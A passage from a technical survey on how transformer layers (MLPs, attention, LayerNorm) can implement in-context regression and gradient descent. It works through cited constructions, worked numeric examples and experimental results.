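In all these constructions and proofs about separate MLPs and attention layers, pretraining fixes the features, and the prompt determines only how to weight them. Kim and Suzuki call their result "in-context feature learning", but their model learns its features during pretraining, and the MLP then computes the same function $h(x)$ for every prompt.

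This limits what such a model can do with an unfamiliar task. Kim and Suzuki proved that a well-trained model's error on a new function is at most of the order of its remaining training loss plus the squared distance between the new function and the closest weighted sum of the learned features. Adding examples to the prompt cannot remove the second term. If the features for the sine task were exactly $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, the model would leave about 94% of the average squared size of $\sin 2x$ unexplained, however many examples it saw. Likewise, if the neurons of an MLP respond only to a shared subspace, the model cannot distinguish two queries that differ only outside that subspace.

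Fixed features can still help with some related tasks. Kim and Suzuki tested the model on the length of the feature vector, $\lVert f(x)\rVert$, which is not a weighted sum of the features. The error dropped sharply once training had found the features, even though the model could not represent this target exactly.

A model that learned features from the prompt would adapt the functions themselves, as a neural network trained on the examples does when its first layer turns towards the direction $\beta$ of the current task. Oko and colleagues note that their model estimates coefficients for a fixed set of polynomials, so it needs about as many examples as polynomial regression in $r$ dimensions. They suggest that a transformer could need fewer if it learned features in context, but leave the question to later work.

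Transformer blocks have the components for at least a simple version of this, provided that an attention layer comes before the MLP. Suppose the labels are $y=(\beta^\top x)^3$, with standard Gaussian inputs and a new unit vector $\beta$ in every prompt. The average of $y_ix_i$ approaches $3\beta$ as the prompt grows, so one linear attention layer can write roughly $3\beta^\top x_j$ into an unused coordinate of every token. An MLP then computes the square and cube of that number, and a second attention layer regresses the labels on the results. The MLP's weights are the same for every prompt, but its features, as functions of the original input, depend on $\beta$. The final regression has only a handful of weights, whereas a regression on all monomials up to degree three in 20 dimensions would have 1,771.

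The same weights fail on the targets of Oko and colleagues. Those targets have no linear component, so the average of $y_ix_i$ is close to zero. If they have a quadratic component, an extra MLP at the start can supply quadratic features, and the first attention layer can then write a multiple of $(\beta^\top x_j)^2-1$ into the spare slot. This value identifies the relevant direction but loses the sign of $\beta^\top x_j$, so the later layers can fit only the part of the target that is the same for $x$ and $-x$.

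## MLPs that compute: starting points, products and gradients through a hidden layer

In the constructions so far, the MLP supplies features and attention does the optimisation. An MLP can also do part of the optimisation. In the simplest case, it gives gradient descent a better starting point. More elaborate constructions use MLPs to multiply numbers, or to compute the errors used to train a small neural network inside the forward pass. Such a network can learn its features from the prompt instead of relying on an MLP's fixed features.

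### A learned starting point

Starting gradient descent from zero makes sense when the task weights average to zero, and von Oswald and colleagues did so in all their experiments. But tasks often have something in common. If the slopes in a family of regression problems all lie near 1.8, a step from 1.8 will usually end closer to the right slope than a step from 0.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, analysed one linear attention layer followed by a linear MLP, which is an MLP without its nonlinear function. Their task weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean $w_0$. They proved that the best possible block predicts

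$$\hat y_q=\Bigl(w_0+A\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\bigl(y_i-w_0^\top x_i\bigr)\,x_i\Bigr)^{\!\top}x_q .$$

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from $w_0$. The matrix $A$ is the preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues found, adjusted for label noise and for the spread of the task weights.

To produce this prediction, attention changes both slots of the query token. The label slot receives $\frac1N\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top A^\top x_q)$, as in a step from zero. The input slot becomes $x_q-\frac1N\sum_i x_i\,(x_i^\top A^\top x_q)$, the same kind of change that GD++ makes. In the last layer of GD++ this change goes unused, but here the MLP multiplies the input slot by $w_0^\top$ and adds the label slot, which gives the formula above.

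For the two earlier examples, $x=1$ with label 2 and $x=0.5$ with label 1, a query of 2 and $A=1$, attention leaves 0.75 in the input slot and 2.5 in the label slot. With $w_0=1.8$, the MLP outputs $1.8\times0.75+2.5=3.85$. The right answer is 4, and a step from $w_0=0$ would have given 2.5.

Without the MLP, the lowest possible error is higher. If the inputs and the task weights have unit variance in each of $d$ directions, and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the extra error is at least

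$$\max\left\{\frac{2}{3(N+1)},\;\frac{(d+\sigma^2)^2}{d\,(N+1)^2}\right\}\lVert w_0\rVert^2 .$$

With 20 dimensions and 40 noiseless examples, the best block with an MLP has an error of 6.9 for any $w_0$. When every coordinate of $w_0$ is 10, the error with attention alone is at least 32.5 higher. This gap shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, because the task weights can be inferred from a long prompt anyway.

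The MLP needs only one hidden neuron for this. The operation is linear, so a learned readout that combined the two slots would work equally well. The theorem is therefore more about a model that has to read its prediction from the label slot alone than about MLPs in general.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also trained six-layer GPT-2 models with softmax attention on these tasks, with and without MLPs. When the task weights averaged zero, the loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without. When every coordinate of the task weights averaged 10, the loss was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without. This agrees with the theorem, but removing the MLPs also removes most of each block's parameters, so the missing starting point may not be the only cause of the higher loss.

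They also prove convergence, but only for a simpler model in which gradient flow trains $w_0$ and $A$ directly. In that model, it reaches the best values even though the loss is not convex. The actual block contains $w_0$ and $A$ only as products of several matrices, and the proof does not extend to training those matrices.

Gradient descent can also start from nonzero weights when it runs for several steps. If a linear MLP in an earlier block subtracts $w_0^\top x_j$ from every label slot, including the query's, the ordinary attention layers continue as if they had already reached $w_0$. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves more generally that $L$ layers of a single-head linear transformer match $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent from any starting weights.

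### Multiplication with a GELU

Linear attention needs no MLP to compute products, because it multiplies values by dot products. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) implements gradient descent in a standard transformer, with softmax, LayerNorm, and inputs and labels in separate tokens. In this construction, softmax attention only moves data between tokens, and the MLP does the arithmetic.

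An MLP adds numbers easily, but multiplying two of them takes a trick. The MLPs here use the GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller. Near zero it is approximately $x/2+x^2/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Because $(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2=2xy$, three GELU neurons can give a product:

$$xy\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\bigl(\mathrm{GELU}(x+y)-\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(y)\bigr).$$

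The approximation is good only for small numbers, so the layer scales its inputs down first and the result back up. To multiply 2 by 3, it could divide both by 10, which gives 5.58 after rescaling, or by 100, which gives 5.996. But smaller inputs need more rescaling, which magnifies any rounding error. To compute sums, the MLP instead adds a large constant to the input, which moves it into the range where the GELU is almost a straight line.

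The construction keeps the regression weights $w$ in the tokens, rather than changing the labels as linear attention does. It takes one example at a time and computes

$$w'=w-2\alpha\bigl(x_1(w^\top x_1-y_1)+\lambda w\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The proof carries this out in nine operations, each of which takes one transformer layer:

1. Copy the input $x_1$ into the token that holds its label.
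2. Compute the prediction $w^\top x_1$.
3. Subtract the label $y_1$.
4. Multiply the difference by $x_1$.
5. Write $w$ into the token.
6. Add the penalty term.
7. Subtract the scaled gradient from $w$.
8. Copy the new weights to the token of the next input, $x_2$.
9. Multiply them by $x_2$ to get a prediction.

Akyürek and colleagues also define a division operation, but only a separate construction for ridge regression needs it. This construction updates the inverse of a matrix one example at a time, so its tokens must hold on the order of $d^2$ numbers, while the tokens for gradient descent need to hold only on the order of $d$.

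At nine layers per example, one pass through 40 examples would take about 360 layers. Merging some of the operations should reduce this, but even two layers per example would come to 80. The best model that Akyürek and colleagues trained on prompts of this length had 16 layers, so it cannot have been using this method. The construction proves that a standard transformer of modest width can do gradient descent, but it is unlikely to be how a trained one does regression.

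### Other losses and sparse weights

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, found a much shallower construction by replacing softmax in the attention with a ReLU of each score, divided by the number of tokens. One attention layer can then take a gradient step over all the examples at once, for any convex loss whose derivative is close to a sum of ReLUs, using one head per ReLU. The squared loss needs only two heads, because its derivative is $s-t$, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)$. The logistic loss used in classification has a smooth curve as its derivative, and the number of heads grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$.

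None of this uses an MLP, because the ReLU in the attention provides the nonlinearity. The MLP is used for the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. After each gradient step, the Lasso algorithm moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, the weights 0.5, 0.05 and $-0.3$ become 0.4, 0 and $-0.2$. This function consists of straight pieces, so an MLP can compute it exactly with about two ReLU neurons per weight. Each transformer layer completes one step of the algorithm, with attention taking the gradient step and the MLP then shrinking the weights.

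### Training a two-layer network in the forward pass

Bai and colleagues then replaced the linear model with a small neural network,

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^K u_k\,r(v_k^\top x),$$

where $r$ is a smooth activation function. The hidden weights $v_k$ determine the features, and the output weights $u_k$ combine them. Gradient descent changes both, so the features themselves now depend on the prompt. For the squared loss, let $g_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on example $i$. The gradients are

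$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k}=\frac1N\sum_i g_i\,r(v_k^\top x_i),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k}=\frac1N\sum_i g_i\,u_k\,r'(v_k^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

Every token contains a full copy of the network's weights, along with its own input and label. For 20-dimensional inputs and 100 hidden neurons, this is more than 2,100 numbers per token. A gradient step takes two transformer layers.

The first attention layer does the forward pass. It compares each token's input with the stored $v_k$, approximates $r$ with a sum of ReLU heads, and writes $f(x_i)$ into the token. The first MLP uses this prediction and the label to compute the derivative of the loss, which is $g_i$ for the squared loss. It writes zero for the query, which has no label.

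The second attention layer does the backward pass and the update together. It forms the products in the two gradient formulas, averages them over the examples, and adds $-\eta$ times the average to the weights in every token. The last MLP clips any weight that has left the permitted range. So $2L$ layers perform $L$ steps of gradient descent, and one more attention layer can turn the final weights into a prediction for the query.

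For example, a transformer can train a network with one hidden neuron, $f(x)=u\,(vx)^2$, on the points of the parabola $y=x^2$ at $x=-1$, 0 and 1. If the network starts at $u=0.5$ and $v=1$, the first attention layer computes predictions of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the MLP computes errors of $-0.5$, 0 and $-0.5$. The gradients for $u$ and $v$ are both $-1/3$. With a learning rate of 0.3, the second attention layer moves the weights to $u=0.6$ and $v=1.1$, which changes $f(x)$ from $0.5x^2$ to $0.726x^2$.

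The theorem in the paper starts this process with all weights at zero, which would make it almost useless. If every $u_k$ is zero, the gradients of the $v_k$ are zero. If $r(0)$ is also zero, as it is for tanh, the gradients of the $u_k$ are zero too and the network never changes. For other activations, all the hidden neurons receive identical updates and stay copies of one another. This is easy to fix. The proof for a single step works for any current weights, so the first layers only have to write suitable random-looking constants into the tokens. The transformer therefore needs a learned starting point here, although in linear regression one is merely convenient.

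### Why errors grow on a nonconvex loss

Each simulated step has a small error because the heads and MLPs only approximate the required functions. If the simulated weights then differ from those of exact gradient descent by a small vector $\delta$, the difference after the next step is about $(I-\eta H)\,\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss.

On a convex loss, $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, so with a small enough learning rate the difference does not grow. The errors from separate steps simply add up, to at most $\ell\eta\varepsilon$ after $\ell$ steps if each gradient is off by $\varepsilon$. The loss of a neural network is not convex. In some directions it curves downwards, and there a gradient step pushes nearby points further apart. If $C$ is the largest curvature in any direction, the bound that Bai and colleagues prove is

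$$\lVert \hat w_\ell-w_\ell\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{C}\,(1+\eta C)^\ell .$$

For $\eta C=0.1$ and 100 steps, this is about 13,800 times $\varepsilon/C$, compared with 10 times $\varepsilon/C$ on a convex loss. To guarantee the same accuracy as in the convex case, each step would have to be about 1,400 times more precise. Because the number of heads grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, the layers would then need about two million times as many heads.

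But this is a worst case, and it only measures how closely the transformer follows the path of exact gradient descent. Bai and colleagues also prove that with a small enough learning rate, the simulated descent reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, with a remainder of order $\varepsilon$ that doesn't grow with the number of steps. The trained network may therefore end up with quite different weights than exact gradient descent would give it and still perform about as well on the training objective.

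*Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids passing gradients through a hidden layer by computing a fixed, general-purpose set of features at the start. Later blocks then fit the weights on these features with the same kind of shrinking steps as for the Lasso. Because the features are fixed, they can't adapt to the prompt.

### Deeper networks and a transformer inside a transformer

Wang, Jiang and Li (2024), in *In-context Learning on Function Classes Unveiled for Transformers*, extended the construction to networks with $n$ layers of width at most $K$. One gradient step takes on the order of $n^2$ transformer layers, each with on the order of $nK^2/\varepsilon^2$ heads and as many MLP neurons. They conclude that deep, narrow networks are easier to simulate than shallow, wide ones, because doubling $K$ quadruples the number of heads per layer, while doubling $n$ only doubles it.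 However, doubling $n$ also quadruples the number of transformer layers.

Their guarantee for several steps assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The loss of a neural network generally isn't. Swapping two hidden neurons doesn't change the output, so if the two neurons differ at a minimum, swapping them gives a second minimum, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one. Wang and colleagues also note that the error stays bounded if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\ell$. But then the total length of training, $\ell\eta$, stays fixed, so extra layers make the steps smaller without training the network for longer.

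*In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reduced the depth to $2n+4$ transformer layers per step for an $n$-layer ReLU network. A six-layer network therefore requires 16 transformer layers per step, or 160 for ten steps. A two-layer network requires eight per step. Bai and colleagues need only two, but their proof requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

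All these designs store the simulated network's weights inside the tokens, which quickly comes to require many parameters. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many are needed for a single dot product between two vectors of 768 numbers, the width of a small language model. An MLP that multiplies them as in Akyürek and colleagues' construction needs at least 4.7 million parameters, plus 1.7 million for the attention that fetches the weights. If the weights are stored in extra tokens at the start of the context, attention can compute the dot product directly with 1.7 million parameters.

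With this layout, Panigrahi and colleagues built a transformer with fewer than 2 billion parameters that can train a complete 125-million-parameter transformer within a forward pass. They estimate that earlier methods would have needed trillions of parameters. Their model is smaller partly because it approximates the gradients. It omits the effect of weight changes on the attention scores, and in the attention layers it updates only the value matrices. Unlike an ordinary language model, it also lets tokens in the training part of the text attend in both directions, because each token's label is the token after it.

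Unlike the purely theoretical constructions, this one ran on real text. It trained GPT-2 on the first 90% of each Wikipedia article and tested it on the rest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 23.3 to 22.6, compared with 22.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. On seven text classification tasks with 32 examples each, average accuracy rose from 50.5% for the small model OPT-125M to 76.4%, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning (74.6%) and the ten times larger OPT-1.3B (75.3%). OPT-125M scored 68.6% with no examples, so much of that gain reflects how badly it uses them.

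Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the similar scores might help to explain what OPT-1.3B does, but two models can reach the same accuracy in very different ways. They also warn that a model able to train an internal model on its prompt could adapt to harmful text without any change to its own weights. Their construction shows that such internal training would fit into a model of ordinary size, though they acknowledge that the construction gives little insight into existing models.

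### Whether training finds such weights

The constructions for neural networks prove that suitable weights exist, but none comes with a proof that training finds them. Bai and colleagues show that a polynomial number of training prompts is enough to learn their algorithms. This is a statistical bound on how much worse a model that fits the training prompts well can do on new ones. It does not establish whether gradient descent will find that model or which algorithm the model will use. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for the simulated network, not for the transformer that simulates it. They also report that in-context learning matched direct training on synthetic data for networks with three, four and six layers, but this is evidence about accuracy, not about which algorithm the transformer used.

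Some newer constructions need fewer resources, which at least makes them more plausible targets for training. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) considers a model that predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the previous $n$ symbols by logistic regression. With ten symbols and $n=5$, there are 100,000 possible histories, each with its own column of weights. But each prediction uses only the column for the current history, and the gradient for that column depends only on how often the history has occurred and what followed it. Attention can collect those counts, and an MLP can approximate the update. A transformer whose depth grows as $\log n$ can carry out on the order of $\log n$ update steps.

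The closest result on training concerns logistic regression rather than a network with a hidden layer. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that one softmax layer with a single head can take an exact gradient step with a normalised length, whereas Bai and colleagues needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ heads for an approximate step. It also proves that training can find such a layer. In the experiments, the training loss fell close to zero and the learned matrices had the predicted form. Each training prompt included random starting weights, and the layer was trained to output the result of a gradient step from those weights. A model trained only to predict labels would have to learn the algorithm without being given its output.

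## Layer normalisation

Normalisation discards the length of each token's vector, which regression needs. The effect depends on where normalisation is applied. Before attention, as is usual in current models, it distorts the hand-built gradient step. After attention, it can perform a useful division. Just before the output, it limits how large a prediction can get.

### Before attention: weighted least squares and a query without a size

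Put RMSNorm in front of the hand-built linear attention layer. A token $(x_i,y_i)$ has $D=d+1$ numbers and length $r_i=\sqrt{\lVert x_i\rVert^2+y_i^2}$, and RMSNorm multiplies it by $\sqrt D/r_i$. The attention layer reads these rescaled tokens, while the residual connection carries the originals past it. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y=\left(\frac{\eta'}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{y_i\,x_i}{r_i^2}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{x_q}{\lVert x_q\rVert},\qquad \eta'=D^{3/2}\eta .$$

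Each example picks up the factor $1/r_i$ twice, once through its key and once through its value. The vector in brackets is one gradient step from zero on the loss

$$L(w)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{(w^\top x_i-y_i)^2}{r_i^2},$$

which is weighted least squares with weights $1/r_i^2$.

The weights do little harm when the labels contain no noise, because the $w$ that fits every example exactly is the same with or without them. When the labels are noisy, the weights introduce a bias, because $r_i$ includes the label. For two examples at $x=1$ with labels 1 and 3, ordinary least squares gives a slope of 2, while weighted least squares, with weights $1/2$ and $1/10$, gives 1.33.

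The weights also help when the scale of the data changes. If every input and label becomes ten times larger, the correct slope and the weighted step stay the same, but a plain gradient step from zero gives a slope 100 times larger. Gradient descent on the weighted loss is stable at any $\eta'$ below 2, however large the inputs are, because no eigenvalue of its Hessian can exceed 1.

The main problem is normalising the query, because only its direction $x_q/\lVert x_q\rVert$ reaches the attention layer. In one dimension, that direction is the query's sign. For the two earlier examples, $x=1$ with label 2 and $x=0.5$ with label 1, the layer predicts $1.13\,\eta$ for every positive query and $-1.13\,\eta$ for every negative one, so no learning rate $\eta$ makes the predictions equal $2x_q$ for all queries.

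Both context tokens look the same after RMSNorm, so the first layer subtracts $0.51\,\eta$ from both labels. With $\eta=1$, the labels become 1.49 at $x=1$ and 0.49 at $x=0.5$. These points no longer lie on a line through zero, so a second layer would have a regression problem that no weight solves exactly.

Adding an extra slot to each token can avoid most of this. If the slot always holds the number 100, it dominates the length of every token with moderate inputs, so RMSNorm divides them all by nearly the same amount. Queries of 2 and 4 then keep almost exactly their ratio of two. For 3 and 300, the ratio falls from 100 to about 32, because 300 is not small compared with the constant. The gradient step therefore still works over a limited range of inputs. Results that rewrite context as a weight change can absorb RMSNorm altogether.

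### What LayerNorm's mean subtraction adds

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives LayerNorm in full as

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the numbers in the token, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops $\mu$ and $\beta$.

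Layer normalisation, before its learned scale and shift, turns every two-number token $(x,y)$ into $(-1,1)$ if $y$ is larger than $x$ and $(1,-1)$ if it is smaller. Examples with positive inputs from the lines $y=2x$ and $y=3x$ therefore all become the same token. Longer tokens lose much less information, but subtracting the mean still mixes the label into the input slots and the inputs into the label slot, so the keys no longer contain only the inputs.

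Adding a slot that holds minus the sum of the others gives every token a mean of zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction changes nothing. More generally, *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that when LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer, an adjusted linear layer followed by RMSNorm computes the same function. A linear layer can't absorb LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation.

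Some models instead normalise the key and query vectors after their projections and leave the values unnormalised. With the hand-built weights, each example then has weight $1/\lVert x_i\rVert$, which no longer depends on its label. But normalisation still removes the query's size. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves that, without $\epsilon$, the normalised query vector is identical for every positive size of a token. With $\epsilon$, the attention score still depends slightly on the token's size, but its sensitivity falls as the inverse cube of that size.

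### Linear attention trained with LayerNorm

Von Oswald and colleagues trained two linear attention models with LayerNorm on their regression task. The first had a single attention layer, preceded by LayerNorm. The second had two attention layers with LayerNorm only between them, so its first layer received the unnormalised tokens.

With LayerNorm, the one-layer and two-layer models both had a higher loss than the same number of gradient steps at a tuned learning rate, and the two-layer model also did worse than two steps of GD++. The one-layer model's predictions resembled those of gradient descent much less than they had without LayerNorm. The two-layer model's predictions stayed fairly similar to those of both methods, though slightly less so for GD++ than for plain gradient descent. Extra heads did not help much, although a second head had removed most of the gap for softmax. This makes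 sense, because a second head can cancel an unwanted term in the first head's output, but both heads receive the same normalised tokens and neither can recover the lengths that normalisation removed.

The number of dimensions probably kept the damage small. Most experiments used inputs with ten coordinates drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1. The length of these inputs varies by only about 14% around its average, so a layer that treats all queries as equally long makes a modest error, though it would be close to useless in one dimension.

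On inputs much larger than those in training, the models with LayerNorm did better than gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm acts as a form of data normalisation, and the weighted loss makes this more precise. If a prompt's inputs and labels grow by a factor $s$, a plain step with a fixed learning rate gives weights $s^2$ times as large as usual, and its error grows sharply. A normalised layer keeps the same estimate of the weights, but its prediction doesn't grow with the query. It can therefore have a smaller error than gradient descent on very large inputs and still predict inaccurately. Von Oswald and colleagues also suspect that the drop in performance from softmax and LayerNorm becomes negligible in deep, wide transformers, but they did not test this.

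### After attention: normalised gradient descent

Normalisation can also act on the attention output, before the residual connection adds it to the token. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) describes this arrangement for linear attention. Early linear attention models divided by the sum of the scores, as softmax does, which made training unstable. Later models replaced this division with RMSNorm on the output.

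This placement is even worse than the usual one for the hand-built regression layer. The attention output at the query is zero everywhere except in the label slot, so dividing it by its length leaves only the sign of the prediction. But some tasks need only a direction. In linear classification, for example, the label is the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so doubling $\theta$ does not change it.

This is the setting of *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. Labels are 1 or $-1$, each example enters as $z_i=y_ix_i$, and a separate token holds the current weights $\theta$. The paper replaces the logistic loss with the closely related exponential loss, $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$. Dividing its negative gradient by the loss itself gives

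$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)}=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}\,z_i}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}} .$$

The right-hand side equals the output of one softmax head with scores $-\theta^\top z_i$ and values $z_i$. Softmax's division by the total sets the length of the step here, whereas in regression it left an unwanted mean label. Each layer adds $\alpha$ times this vector to $\theta$, so $L$ layers perform $L$ steps without a normalisation layer.

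Standard normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, $\lVert\nabla L\rVert$, instead of by the loss. Applying RMSNorm to the head's output produces this version, because the factor $1/L(\theta)$ cancels when the vector is divided by its own length. The paper mentions this in a remark, but its theorems cover only the layer without RMSNorm.

Normalising the step makes depth much more useful. Once $\theta$ classifies every example correctly, the loss and its gradient shrink exponentially as $\theta$ grows, so plain gradient descent becomes very slow. With a single example $z=1$ and a learning rate of 1, plain descent from zero reaches $\theta\approx4.6$ after 100 steps, while dividing each step by the loss gives $\theta=100$. With many examples, both methods approach the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. The error in direction falls roughly as $1/L$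 with normalised steps, but only as $\log\log L/\log L$ with plain ones.

### A layer taught by plain gradient descent

The layer is trained to match one plain gradient step from a random unit vector $\theta_0$, but the paper proves that it converges to the normalised step, provided that the number of examples is at least of order $d^2$. Throughout training, each weight matrix has only one nonzero block, a multiple of the identity. The multiple for the step size converges to a value near $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and the multiple for the scores to a value near 1, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's learning rate and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the inputs.

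The paper takes this as a sign that transformers may learn algorithms different from the one they are trained to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that a softmax head cannot leave out the division. At a random $\theta_0$ the loss is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the learned step size cancels the division almost exactly, and the layer reproduces the target algorithm as closely as its architecture allows. This cancellation also explains why the training loss could come close to zero although the two algorithms differ.

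They differ when the layer runs repeatedly, because $\theta$ then grows and the loss falls. In tests with 500 examples in 20 or 30 dimensions, the looped layer stayed very close to normalised gradient descent after every step and found the true direction more accurately than plain descent did. This held for inputs from Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions with random correlations, none of which occurred in training.

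In a further experiment without the teacher, the researchers trained looped models with 5, 10 and 20 repetitions from scratch, using the true direction of $\theta$ as the target. More repetitions gave a lower loss, and the weights of the 20-step model had the same block pattern as the construction. No proof covers this case, but this result is better evidence that the task itself favours the algorithm, because the target does not involve gradient descent.

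### Dividing by the variance of the inputs

Gradient descent needs many steps because it has to approximate a division by repeated multiplication. For regression with one input and an intercept, the least-squares prediction at a query $u$ is

$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the context inputs and $C$ their covariance with the labels. Linear attention computes sums and products, so it can supply every quantity here but not the ratio. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, obtains the ratio from LayerNorm, an idea that goes back to the division operation of Akyürek and colleagues.

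The model has two layers, two heads and four numbers per token, with LayerNorm on the attention output. The first layer subtracts the mean input and mean label from every token. In the second layer, one head computes $C(u-\bar x)$, scaled down to a tiny number $s$, and the other computes $V$. Together they write

$$(V,\;s,\;-s,\;-V)$$

at the query. The mean is zero, and because $s$ is tiny, the standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$. LayerNorm therefore turns $s$ into $\sqrt2\,s/V$, which is the required division. The readout then reverses the scaling. The two large entries also prevent the normalisation from reducing the output to a sign, as it does in the hand-built gradient step.

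For the two recurring examples, $V=0.0625$, $C=0.125$ and the ratio is 2. A query of 2 gives $1.5+2\times1.25=4$, the right answer, with no learning rate to tune. The method does not extend directly to several inputs, where $V$ becomes a matrix and one division is not enough. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) gave an earlier construction that let the query affect the averages and needed long prompts to make that error negligible, whereas the newer one masks the query out of the averages.

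Hagiwara trained this architecture ten times on prompts with 50 examples. The target was the least-squares prediction rather than the noisy label, and a penalty on the output weights encouraged a simple solution. If the model divides by $V$ as in the construction, the factor $1/\sigma$ that LayerNorm applies at the query in the second layer should rise and fall with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation was 0.97 and 0.99 in two of the runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the other eight.

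The run with a correlation of 0.97 had the lowest test error, 0.000058. But two runs with correlations of 0.35 and 0.46 had errors of 0.000095 and 0.000090, lower than the 0.000109 of the run with a correlation of 0.99. Evidently, models either can solve the task without this particular division or perform it somewhere the test did not cover.

Hagiwara found that the output of the most accurate run was almost exactly $\bar y+\frac CV(u-\bar x)$. This confirms that the model learned its target, though a model could compute the same output in other ways. Four plain gradient steps at the best learning rate had nearly the same error (0.000061), while one step had a far higher one (0.043). Two layers can perform only two plain steps, which is evidence against plain gradient descent. GD++ is harder to exclude, because two of its layers produce a polynomial of the same degree as four plain steps,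 and Hagiwara did not test it. Hagiwara notes that larger models might still use gradient descent, since this model's small size may have forced the more compact solution.

### At the end: predictions that cannot grow

Many transformers apply one last normalisation before the readout that produces the prediction. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, proved that this puts a ceiling on the output. For a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers,

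$$\lVert\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)\rVert\le\sqrt d\,\max_k|\gamma_k|+\lVert\beta\rVert,$$

whatever $z$ is. RMSNorm obeys the same bound without $\beta$. Any continuous readout of such vectors has a largest and a smallest possible value, so the prediction stays between two fixed numbers for every prompt.

With a width of 256, a scale of 1 and no shift, the normalised vector has a length of at most 16. If the readout takes its dot product with a vector of length 0.5, the prediction lies between $-8$ and 8, so the model cannot match the line $2x$ beyond $x=4$. A linear model trained by gradient descent has unbounded predictions, so a model with a final normalisation can match them only on a limited range. The original transformer ends every block with a normalisation, so its predictions are also bounded if the readout directly follows the last block.

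When normalisation comes before attention and the MLP, the residual connections carry the original vectors past it, so it does not limit the output in this way, but it does limit how much the context can contribute. The query's final vector is its initial embedding plus the updates from all the layers. Each update is computed from normalised vectors, so its size is bounded for a given number of examples. With a linear readout and no normalisation before it, the prediction is therefore a fixed function of the query plus a bounded term that depends on the context. Such a model could follow $2x$ or $-x$ to arbitrarily large inputs, but it could not do both depending on the prompt.

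With a final normalisation, the prediction levels off as the query grows. The embedding of a very large query outweighs all the updates, and normalisation keeps only the embedding's direction. This fits what Naim and colleagues observed in trained models, where the predictions settled at the same limits whatever examples the prompt contained.

They also tested whether the final normalisation was hiding an otherwise correct regression algorithm. Their 12-layer softmax models learned lines $a+bx$ with $a$, $b$ and $x$ between $-1$ and 1. In the tests, the coefficients came from the wider range $-c$ to $c$. The table gives the mean squared errors, with the error of always predicting zero for comparison.

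| Model | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=5$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final LayerNorm | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Final LayerNorm, scale fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 5.76 | 38.68 |
| No final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.11 | 44.44 |

Least squares is exact in every column. Raising the ceiling or removing it and retraining barely changed the error at small $c$ and increased it at large $c$. Deleting the layer from a trained model without retraining raised the error to 434 even at $c=1$, but this result is not very informative because the readout was trained on normalised vectors.

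A further test multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor $c$. Least squares multiplies its prediction by $c$ as well, but the predictions of both models, with and without the final normalisation, grew too slowly. Removing the final normalisation cannot restore this property for arbitrarily large labels, because the layers inside the model also normalise the labels before attention uses them. However, the bound imposed by this normalisation does not alone explain why the errors already rise sharply at $c=3$.

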